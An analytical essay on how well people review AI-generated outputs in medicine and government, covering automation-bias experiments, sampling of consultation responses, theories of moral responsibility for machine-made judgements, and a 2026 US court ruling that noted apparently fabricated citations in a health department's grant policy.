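Biro and colleagues published the doctors' experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, Epocrates reports, and all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

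Epocrates also reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. Fewer sent faulty drafts untouched, so some must have edited a draft and left the error in. A department that counts edits as evidence of careful review could overlook such errors, because a reviewer may improve the tone of a paragraph without noticing that it is wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may explain part of this result, but these figures do not show how many errors the doctors would have missed in a colleague's draft.

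Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to accept or reject each figure. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

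Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, but their success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules on what to count. In one table, the suggested figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular accounting rule, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

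Mistyped figures resemble the clerical errors in a consultation, such as a response logged twice. Deciding whether the tenants' complaint counts as opposition to the grant is more like applying the rules. The experiment therefore suggests that review works best on the mistakes that involve the least judgement. Officials who know the policy should do better on mistakes that involve more judgement than people who had just read a short tutorial, but the experiment cannot show how much better.

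Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy did not fall. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, although the bonus was only 75p. Participants who had been sceptical about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors than those who liked it.

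A review screen can create the same pressure as the first of these conditions. If accepting a theme takes one click and changing it requires a written reason, reviewers will probably make fewer changes, including fewer necessary ones.

Experts have done better in some studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. The rate was higher than 7% among assessments where the advice was wrong, because the 560 include those where the AI was right. In another 29 of the 560, the experts corrected a wrong judgement after seeing good advice. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

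*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had little reason to check properly, since they were online workers with no stake in what they were judging.

That explanation is only partly convincing, because Biro's doctors were also doing a familiar task. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU institutions' data protection authority, describes a similar result for 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. Expertise probably helps, but a department cannot assume it is enough.

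Most of these experiments concern right and wrong answers, but officials who revise a model's draft also have to judge its emphasis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own views. An official who has spent an hour working on a draft may likewise think its emphasis is right partly because the work has shifted their own view.

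### Review in government offices

In Australia's trial of Microsoft Copilot, agencies relied largely on users to find and correct false statements. For *Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, Lamchek and Trieu (2026) interviewed 14 people at two large government units in May and June 2024. Agencies could not take Copilot apart or modify it, but they tested it with their systems and relied on assurances from Microsoft.

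Most of the people interviewed thought the risk was low and easy to manage. They mainly used Copilot on documents and meetings they knew well, where they expected to spot mistakes. That expectation is reasonable for someone summarising a meeting they attended, but less so for someone summarising a long report they have never read. One respondent said that Copilot could mislead people who couldn't check its answers to technical questions. Some conceded that an official under pressure, such as from hundreds of public emails a day, might send replies written by Copilot without reading them.

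Lamchek and Trieu conclude that agencies placed too much confidence in users who may lack the time, knowledge or experience to check the output properly. They base this on what respondents told them and did not measure how carefully anyone checked. They also identify a conflict that any department would face. Agencies expected the tool to save users time even after they reviewed its output, so every minute spent checking reduced the benefit that justified buying it.

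They also describe how an AI search changes the work of review. With an ordinary search engine, an official chooses the keywords, decides which results to open, and judges each page before using it. With Copilot, the official receives a finished answer and has one chance to check it. The official must then make all those judgements at once, without seeing the pages Copilot left out.

Better models may not solve this problem. Lamchek and Trieu note that people may trust a tool more and check it less as it becomes more accurate. Copilot has improved since 2024, so its users probably see fewer mistakes now, but they may be less prepared for the ones that remain.

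Human review worked as intended in one UK case. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in UK public services between June and August 2025. One described a council social worker who had used Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the participant said that the person concerned might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read it.

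She caught the mistake. The researchers heard about it second-hand, and it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes get through, because people can't report the ones they don't notice. The mistake also seems to have been obvious. A summary that described the right person but left out one fall at home would have been much harder to catch.

Checking habits vary widely even within one profession. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, includes 141 who used AI to write consultation notes. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all the notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Some of the difference may come from the tools they used or the patients they saw.

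### How long review takes

In the Scottish test of Consult, the median check took 23 seconds. At that rate, one person would need about 64 hours, or almost nine working days, to check 10,000 responses. The real total would probably be higher, because a few long responses can add a lot of time without affecting the median. A typical adult can read about 90 words in 23 seconds, with no time left to think about the themes. Beck's participants spent nearly a minute on each table and still got a third of their answers wrong.

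The water review is harder to interpret. The experts' 22 hours average about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,114 responses, enough to read six or seven words, so they cannot have read every response. Even if ten experts had each spent 22 hours, they would have had only 16 seconds per response.

But the government described the 22 hours as time spent checking the tool's results, which could mean examining the theme list, a sample of responses, or both. All but 1,769 of the responses came through campaigns, whose participants often send the same text, and nobody needs to read thousands of identical letters. If the experts had read only the other 1,769, they would have had about 45 seconds for each. Staff may also have read responses at other times, such as while writing the report. The figure is not evidence that the experts were careless, but it does mean that a statement that they checked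 the results can't be taken to mean they read the responses.

Time records can rule out a thorough review more easily than they can confirm one. In Beck's experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong, so a manager cannot tell from the time spent whether a particular check was good. However, participants who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors once the researchers allowed for other differences between people.

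### What a random sample can miss

Departments can save time by checking a random sample, as long as they know what a clean result means. Suppose a tool gives 2% of responses the wrong label, and an official checks 150. Each response has a 98% chance of being correct, so the chance of finding no errors is:

0.98^150 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

An official who finds no errors in 150 responses can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 2%. In a consultation with 10,000 responses, there could still be up to 200 wrong labels.

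This calculation assumes the official recognises every error in the sample. If the errors require judgement and the official catches only 31% of them, as Beck's participants did with the hardest kind, the chance of finding no errors rises to about 39% (0.9938^150). A department could then approve a tool with a 2% error rate, believing its sample had ruled out a rate that high.

A smaller sample is also more likely to miss a rare point. If 20 people in 10,000 mention the same safety problem, a 5% sample has about a 36% chance of missing all of them (0.95^20). The table compares larger samples and uses the 23-second check to estimate the time each would take.

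| Responses read, out of 10,000 | Time at 23 seconds each | Chance of missing a point made by 5 people | Chance of missing a point made by 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 hours | 77% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 6.4 hours | 59% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 12.8 hours | 33% | 1% |

Reading 2,000 responses is manageable for a large consultation, and an official who does so will very likely see the point that 20 people made. The official may see it only once or twice, though, and still has to recognise that it matters. If only five people made a point, there is a one-in-three chance that none of their responses will be in the sample.

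The sample also has to suit the way errors are distributed. The Scottish reviewers' corrections were concentrated in a few themes, so a department would learn more about the errors by sampling each theme separately than by drawing 150 responses from the whole consultation.

### Ceremonial review and Ben Green's objection

Review is ceremonial if the reviewer lacks the power or the knowledge to change the result, because it then meets only the signature reading of the augment-not-decide principle. Review that meets the power reading is substantive. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

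Official descriptions of review often omit details that would show how thorough it was. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found the same gap in the research. Researchers call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, what evidence that person sees, or whether they can overrule it. Few studies measure whether the oversight works. A sentence such as "officials reviewed all AI outputs" could describe a team that coded 500 responses independently, or one person who read the summary for tone.

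Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe it. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he found that the evidence suggests they cannot. If he is right, the requirement leaves a faulty tool's flaws in place, gives officials and the public a false sense of security, makes the tool look legitimate, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

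Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their form of oversight works. The public could then review both, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

Imperfect review is better than none if the department would have used the tool anyway. Suppose the tool mislabels 500 of 10,000 responses and reviewers catch 200 of those errors, leaving 300. But if staff working without the tool would have made only 250 errors, and the department adopted it because it expected reviewers to catch its mistakes, the report has 50 more errors than it would have had without the tool. Green is mainly worried about this second situation.

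Another reply is that his conclusion about people's abilities is too general. He was writing about algorithms that inform government decisions, such as scores that predict whether someone will commit another crime. A reviewer usually cannot check such a prediction because the event has not happened yet, but an official can check a summary against the original document. The studies in which experts did well also suggest that review can work under the right conditions. However, the doctors in Biro's experiment could check the drafts against the messages in front of them, and most still failed to deal with the errors.

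The EDPS takes a third position. It agrees with Green that adding a person does not guarantee better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability, but it thinks careful design can make oversight effective. Where people rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the EDPS recommends that the organisation treat the system as if it were operating on its own and put safeguards in place accordingly. Like Green, the EDPS would expect a department to show that its reviewers catch mistakes before relying on them to do so.

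### Review designs and the evidence for them

The best-supported change is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that check software for security flaws, cites research that found this reduces over-reliance on AI. For a consultation, two officials could each code 200 responses without seeing the tool's labels and then compare all three sets. The Department for Transport's tool scored much lower in its blind test than when researchers edited its answers, which suggests that blind coding could reveal a lot that editing misses.

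Blind coding takes more time than editing and covers only the sampled responses. It also does not always stop people from following bad advice. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements.

The evidence for source links is more mixed. Copilot users told Lamchek and Trieu that its references helped to some extent, for instance by revealing that an answer came from an outdated document. One wanted links to the exact place in a document or recording, because searching a long one was laborious. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A link to the relevant paragraph makes checking much easier than a link to a 60-page file does.

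Seeded errors are mistakes that a manager plants in the material to see whether reviewers find them. Suppose a manager plants 20 wrong labels, and reviewers find 14 of them (70%), along with 35 real errors. If they also caught 70% of the real errors, there were about 50 in total, and about 15 remain. The manager then has to remove any planted errors the reviewers missed, so that they do not end up in the report.

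This estimate depends on which errors are planted. Beck's participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules, so a manager who planted only typing mistakes would overestimate how many errors reviewers catch. There is also little reason to expect planted errors to make reviewers more careful. Beck's participants who saw three wrong figures at the start did no better on the remaining tables than those who saw three correct ones. Planted errors are a good way to measure review, and Biro's team and Beck's both used them for that. Showing reviewers what they missed might also help them improve, but Beck's experiment did not test this.

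A second reader can look specifically for omissions. This person reads the responses first, lists the points that a fair summary should contain, and then checks the summary for each one. A reader who starts with the summary instead may come to see its selection of points as the natural one.

The evidence for this method comes from AI reviewers. Fox and colleagues found that rewording the instructions or asking a model several times did little to help it notice omissions. It did much better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The best of the original eight designs flagged 8.3% of notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of complete notes. With this method in a single prompt, the model flagged 36.9% of notes that had an omission and 6.2% of complete ones. A more elaborate version, which checked each fact separately, found fewer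 omissions (24.6%) but wrongly flagged fewer complete notes (2.7%) and named the missing fact.

These results indirectly support using a human second reader, since people and models may miss things for different reasons. They also show the limits of using another model as the second reader. The method often failed when the omitted fact was still mentioned in passing elsewhere in the note, and even the more sensitive version missed 63% of the notes with an omission. A department could use a model to find some of the gaps, but it would still need a person who had read the responses.

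## Who owns a judgement that no person consciously made

Suppose a health department asks the public how to improve family doctors' services. 600 people complain that there are no free appointments for weeks, and another 300 say they cannot use the online booking form. A sorting tool merges the two complaints into one theme, "difficulty getting an appointment", and counts 900 responses under it. An official has half an hour to approve a list of 40 themes. This heading looks sensible, so she leaves it unchanged. The minister then tells Parliament that 900 patients had difficulty getting an appointment and announces money for more doctors, which will do little for the 300 people who cannot use the form.

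Nobody decided to merge the two complaints. The engineers had told the model to combine similar themes, but they never saw these responses. The official didn't know that the heading covered both, and the minister knew only the total. Even so, the merger changed what Parliament heard and may have changed how the government spent money.

### The responsibility gap

The classic argument that nobody is responsible in such cases comes from Andreas Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the idea that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

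Ordinary machines fit this idea well. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down their house is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Operators of more complex machines can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, and if they then switch it on, they accept responsibility for that behaviour.

Matthias argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do, because nobody has enough control over them. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can only test it and watch what it does. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted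 or prevented this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

The engineers who built the sorting tool are in much the same position as the lift manufacturer. They could not have predicted that the model would merge these two complaints. If the official and the minister also lacked the relevant knowledge, nobody is responsible for the merger.

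However, Matthias was most concerned with machines that people cannot supervise. He considers requiring an expert to check each result and take responsibility for it, but rejects this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because its makers intended it for places without an expert. Other machines react too fast for anyone to follow. A health department has experts, and a consultation report can wait a few days, so if nobody examined the merger, it is because of how the department organised the work. The lifts Matthias describes also keep learning while in use, whereas a sorting model normally stays fixed while it works through the responses, so staff can test it on an earlier consultation first.

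Matthias's argument also depends on what counts as knowing the facts. He says that statistics on how often lifts perform well do not help assign responsibility, because they cannot rule out a particular error. But a café owner who never checks the fridge is responsible when a customer falls ill, even without being able to predict which one. Similarly, the engineers could foresee that the model would sometimes combine complaints that need different solutions, even though they could not foresee this merger, so they are responsible for taking reasonable precautions.

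Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through taxes and insurance. No such arrangement exists for a misleading count. The 300 people who cannot use the form bear the harm themselves, and may never find out why the government overlooked them.

### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named this the problem of many hands in his article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he complains that writers on political ethics tend to picture a leader facing a dilemma alone.

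Thompson prefers to judge each person separately, holding people responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the two usual solutions. One holds the person at the top responsible, which here means a minister who saw only a total. The other holds the whole organisation responsible, including staff who had never heard of the consultation.

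Language models add contributors from outside government, such as the company that trained the model. Many of the people involved will have an excuse. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson explains why several common excuses fail. Ignorance does not excuse people who were negligent or who avoided finding out. To be responsible, an executive who rewards fast drilling on an oil rig need only foresee that the crew will probably skip some safety procedures, not which ones. Thompson's approach is more convincing here than Matthias's because it matches how we judge the café owner.

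Another excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. If the official could use this excuse, so could any colleague who might have replaced her, and nobody would be responsible. Officials also say they had no choice, which usually means they did not choose their options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The official could approve the list or send it back and delay the report. She is responsible for her choice between them, but not for having only half an hour.

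Thompson also recommends describing the outcome as precisely as possible. It is hard to say who caused "a misleading statement to Parliament", but easier to say who approved 40 headings without seeing what they combined. The table applies his criteria to four of the people involved.

| Person | Contribution | What they could have known | What they could have done instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Told the model to combine similar themes | It would sometimes combine complaints that need different solutions | Shown users which themes it had merged |
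| Manager | Allowed half an hour for 40 themes | This left 45 seconds per theme | Allowed more time |
| Official | Approved the list | Some headings might hide important differences | Asked for the original themes, or reported that she had not seen them |
| Minister | Cited the total | A total depends on how somebody grouped the responses | Asked what the heading covered |

Each of them made a small mistake at most, but together they misinformed Parliament. Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more harm than its members deserve blame for. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and describes a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members are. Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that both men are too quick to find a shortfall in individual responsibility. The table partly supports that reply, since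 all four people could have acted differently. But a list of small mistakes does not show who must explain the figure to Parliament and correct it.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation.

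One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, so operators estimated the level from another tank. That tank stayed full during the accident, so they believed there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The health official had a similar problem, because her screen showed a total of 900 without showing that it combined two complaints.

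Official rules can also push blame onto operators. Elish explains that an autopilot meets American certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A department could get the same result by stressing that users can edit anything its tool produces, because any mistake left in the report would then look like a user's failure to edit it.

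The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Press reports blamed the machine. By then, investigators had spent months on the causes, and it was clear that the technicians could have learned of the overdoses only from patients who said they felt pain. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, so a department has good reason not to name a culprit in the first few days.

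South African MPs had a similar concern about the two officials whom the communications department suspended over its draft AI policy. That case may not fit Elish's description, because anyone can look up a reference, whereas the health official could not see the merger on her screen. Elish also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She gives a reason to be suspicious of blame by showing where it tends to go, but she does not say who should answer for the mistake instead.

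### Adoption, and why AI cannot be an author

Under the adoption view, whoever issues a statement as their own must answer for it, regardless of who made the judgement behind it. Academic journals took this position in 2023, after some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, concluded that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. A tool is also not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work. The human authors therefore answer for the whole paper, including any text a tool wrote.

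These reasons apply however good the tool is and however much it wrote. Even a model that sorted every response perfectly could not appear before a parliamentary committee, correct the record or face consequences.

In the health case, the department answers for its theme list and the minister for citing the total. They are answerable because they adopted the tool's output, even though nobody intended to merge the two complaints, and neither can shift responsibility to the tool. If an MP asks why the report combined the complaints, the minister cannot give the original reason, because nobody had one. But the department can find out what happened, decide whether the merger was defensible and publish separate counts.

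Adopting a theme list improves on the way operators accept responsibility in Matthias's account. A lift operator accepts responsibility before knowing what the lift will do, but a department adopts the list after the tool has produced it and can reject it.

However, having to answer for something is different from deserving blame for it. Matthias notes that calling people responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that they deserve reactions such as praise, blame or resentment. Adopting a judgement creates a duty to explain it and put things right, but does not establish that the person who signed did anything wrong.

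The comparison with journals is also weaker for junior staff. Researchers usually choose to submit a paper, decide when it is ready and take credit for it. The health official approved the list because it was her job, by a deadline someone else set, and the report may not mention her. The department and the minister are more like authors, since they decide to publish and speak in their own names.

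### When it is fair to blame the person who signs

Blaming the official for the merger is fair only if she could have known about it and acted differently. Suppose she had a full day to review the list, and the screen showed the original themes under each heading, but she approved the list without looking at them. She deserves blame because she could easily have found the merger.

In the original case, she had 45 seconds per theme and could not see what the tool had combined, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing the merger. She might still be at fault for something smaller, such as telling the minister's office that she had checked the list when she had only read the headings. If she had asked for more time and her manager had refused, her manager would deserve most of the blame. In every version, she would have to explain what she did, but what she deserves blame for would change.

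A duty to answer can also become an empty gesture. Thompson warns that leaders sometimes "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. In South Africa, the minister and his department took full responsibility for weak oversight, but the two officials were the ones suspended. Bovens's definition of accountability requires that consequences be possible. For the health minister, answering should at least mean correcting the figure in Parliament and reconsidering any spending that relied on it.

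Institutions set most of the conditions that make blame fair. A department that wants to hold officials responsible for what they sign must give them enough time to examine it, let them delay a report, and choose tools that show which themes they merged. At ten minutes per theme, checking the whole list would take less than seven hours, far less than sorting thousands of responses by hand. If the department does not provide these conditions, the people who set the workload and bought the tool are more to blame for the merger than the official is.

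People who have the knowledge and power to fix a faulty process but fail to do so can be responsible for the harm it causes. Thompson calls this design responsibility. But many people may have designed the process. Some may have left, and those who noticed the fault may have lacked the power to fix it.

His solution is to appoint people in advance to monitor the process and make or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect this. These people need to understand the organisation well and be free from pressure, but the two requirements can conflict. For example, the engineers who built the sorting tool know the most about its mergers but also have the most reason to defend it.

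Design responsibility should not be an excuse to ignore individual mistakes. The 9/11 Commission chose not to assign individual blame, and Thompson argues that this made its report a poorer guide for future decision-makers. In the health case, a review that blamed only "the process" would not reveal whether the manager knew that half an hour was too short.

### The argument that human reasoning is opaque too

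People also make judgements unconsciously. An analyst who read all 900 responses might combine the two complaints out of habit, then give a reason that played no part in the choice. Nicholas Caputo, a professor of government and policy at Johns Hopkins University, makes this point about officials in general.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when an examiner refuses a disability claim, nobody can verify that the stated reasons are the real ones, and the examiner may not know either. He cites psychological research showing that people often cannot identify what influenced their judgements. American administrative law deals with this by requiring written records. Caputo thinks these records hold experts accountable for what they say they did, which may differ from what they did.

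An AI model might eventually be easier to examine. Interpretability researchers study which parts of a neural network respond to which inputs and how information moves through it. Caputo suggests that better methods might let an overseer tell whether a model had really considered an alternative proposed in a public comment. In the health case, they might show whether the model had distinguished a lack of appointments from an unusable form before merging the complaints.

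Matthias drew a similar comparison in 2004 but was less hopeful. He pointed out that we cannot look inside other people's heads, so we rely on examinations and psychological tests, and that we can learn what a neural network knows only by testing it in much the same way. Caputo's argument depends on interpretability research providing another way. He admits that the field is young, gives limited insight into large models and may not develop as he hopes.

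His argument also depends on overseers being able to examine the model's internal workings. A department that uses a commercial model through a supplier's online service normally sees only the output, so it would have to rely on the supplier or an auditor with greater access.

Even with full access, overseers would need a standard to compare the model's reasoning with. Caputo's most ambitious proposal is systems that pursue the objectives set in legislation. The law specifies what an examiner should consider in a disability claim, but not how broad a consultation theme should be, so somebody would still have to judge whether the two complaints belonged together.

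Even a complete explanation of the merger would not identify who must answer for it. Caputo distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing who is responsible for it. He wants agencies to record which officials are responsible for each AI system, and warns that officials may use an apparently neutral system to hide political choices. His argument is a good reply to the view that human judgements are always conscious and open to inspection, but it does not remove the need for adoption.

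Departments can learn more about their tools without waiting for interpretability research. The health department could run the same responses through its tool 20 times, in a different order each time. If the tool merged the two complaints in 15 of the runs, the department would know about the problem before anyone approved the list. As tools become easier to examine, the departments that chose them will find it harder to claim they didn't know about such problems.

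## Who answers when a published report is wrong

A department that adopts a theme list becomes answerable for it, but someone outside the department has to be able to demand an answer. A patient who could not use the online booking form might complain to an MP or ask a court to review how the minister spent the money. The court would consider whether the minister's decision was lawful, which it can be even if the report behind it contains mistakes. MPs can ask about any mistake, but they usually cannot cancel the decision themselves.

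### The US teen pregnancy grants

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the rules for its grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress created the grant programme in 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. By law, three-quarters of the money pays for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest for developing and testing new ones.

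On 23 June, HHS published two notices inviting grant applications. Applicants had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later, HHS cancelled most of the existing grants, which were due to run until 2028. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds* reports that it cancelled 53 out of 67, worth about $67 million.

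Two counties, a Planned Parenthood organisation and SIECUS, a sex education group, sued in July. On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the new policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). American courts use this phrase when an agency has not made or explained a decision reasonably, for example because it ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence it had.

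Cooper noticed that some of the studies HHS cited on body literacy seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He quoted a declaration from the plaintiffs that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up. The other three were not in the journals named, but had titles similar to articles in other journals.

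HealthDay (2026) attributes this count to Cooper himself. He relied on it, but he did not investigate the references or find that anyone at HHS had used AI. HHS did not respond when The Washington Post asked for comment.

### How much the false citations mattered

The false citations take up one sentence of Cooper's 61-page opinion, plus the quotation from the declaration. He gave three reasons for thinking the policy was probably arbitrary:

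- Some of its terms were too vague to follow, such as the ban on "normalizing" sexual activity.
- Parts of it contradicted the evidence, overlooked important problems or pursued aims that Congress had not intended.
- HHS had changed its position without acknowledging or explaining the change.

The citations come under the second reason, where Cooper criticised six features of the policy, including body literacy. He had grounds besides the citations for doubting it. HHS itself had described a "near absence" of body literacy education standards. The plaintiffs also gave evidence that no existing pregnancy prevention programme both centred on body literacy and met the other new requirements, which would mean there was no proven programme to repeat.

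His objections to the abstinence requirement did not depend on the citations. Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education, which suggested that it did not intend the $101 million for the same purpose. The plaintiffs had also provided evidence that teaching only abstinence was generally ineffective, and HHS had not rebutted it.

Cooper would therefore probably have reached the same result if HHS had cited no studies. HealthDay opened by reporting that he ruled that officials had backed the requirements with studies that appear not to exist, which makes the citations sound more decisive than they were. The citation problems did weaken support for the body literacy requirement, since five sound studies would have given HHS evidence to weigh against the plaintiffs'. An agency with plenty of good evidence might survive a challenge despite one invented reference.

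The memorandum opinion also shows why an agency cannot correct its evidence in court as easily as the White House replaced its faulty report on children's health. American judges assess a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all programmes would have to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible, but gave it no weight because it came from a lawyer and contradicted the notices. By the same logic, HHS could not defend the June notices with better studies found in August, and would have to issue new notices.

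The ruling has limits as a precedent. Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocks the policy only until a final ruling, and the government can appeal it. Cooper worked quickly and without the full record, and he warned that tentative conclusions may change. The government had barely defended the policy on its merits, arguing that a full discussion was impossible in an emergency hearing.

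### What the injunction left undone

Cooper refused to restore the cancelled grants for the time being. Many claims based on a contract with the US government belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, and judges have not settled whether grant agreements of this kind are contracts. He also saw a risk that HHS could not recover the money if he ordered it to pay and turned out to be wrong.

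So the organisations that had lost their grants still did not have them back. King County, in Washington state, had told the court that three years of research would largely be wasted if its study ran out of money. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already begun laying off staff. The head of SIECUS welcomed the ruling in *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Public Citizen, but said that communities still lacked the programmes they had relied on.

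By late September, HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million, according to a letter from members of Congress described in NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). Bridgercare, a Montana non-profit that taught in 21 counties, told NPR that it would have to lay off staff and that some young people would go without sex education.

The plaintiffs asked Cooper on 2 September to make HHS hold the unspent money. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists filings on this request up to 16 September but no ruling after August. On 30 September, the last day of the financial year, HHS awarded the consulting firm Guidehouse a contract for adolescent services worth up to $86.1 million. IBTimes UK notes that public records do not establish that the contract money came from the cancelled grants.

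Hennepin County, the Minnesota plaintiff, is challenging that contract separately. Its lawyers allege that HHS made the award with unusual haste and out of public view, according to *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If the county wins, it will be because of how HHS awarded the contract, and the false citations have no obvious part in that dispute.

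### The duty to consider what people said

Courts can also examine whether a public body listened to the people it consulted. In England, the basic rules come from a 1985 case about school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, explain them well enough for people to respond, and allow enough time for responses. It must conscientiously take those responses into account before it decides. The UK Supreme Court endorsed these rules in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* in 2014.

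A minister can take responses into account without reading them all. Officials can sort and summarise them, but the summary has to be good enough for its purpose. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a minister is legally taken to know whatever the department's officials know. If the law requires the minister to consider a point, it is not enough for an official to have read it, and it seems even less likely to be enough for a tool to have processed it.

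This does not make machine sorting unlawful. A tool that processes all 50,000 responses may give a minister a more complete picture than a tired team that skims them, and officials can consider the themes conscientiously even though the tool cannot. The risk is that the themes can hide important details. In the health example, the minister never considered the booking form because of the merged theme. If the department had asked people how they wanted to book, that omission would be hard to defend. If it had asked about opening hours, a judge might decide that the minister had no duty to consider the form.

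DSIT has acknowledged that the law is uncertain. Its May 2025 record for Consult mentions "legal and process-based concerns" about using AI while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". The team was working through these questions with lawyers and individual departments. A tool can more plausibly be said to read responses than to consider them. A department would be in a stronger position if it could show which official considered the themes and which original responses that official read.

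DSIT also reasons that Consult needs no appeals process because it makes no decisions. A respondent who wants to complain must use whatever procedure the department has for its consultations. That is reasonable for complaints about the final decision, but someone whose response the tool misread would first have to find out how it was classified, which a published table of percentages does not show.

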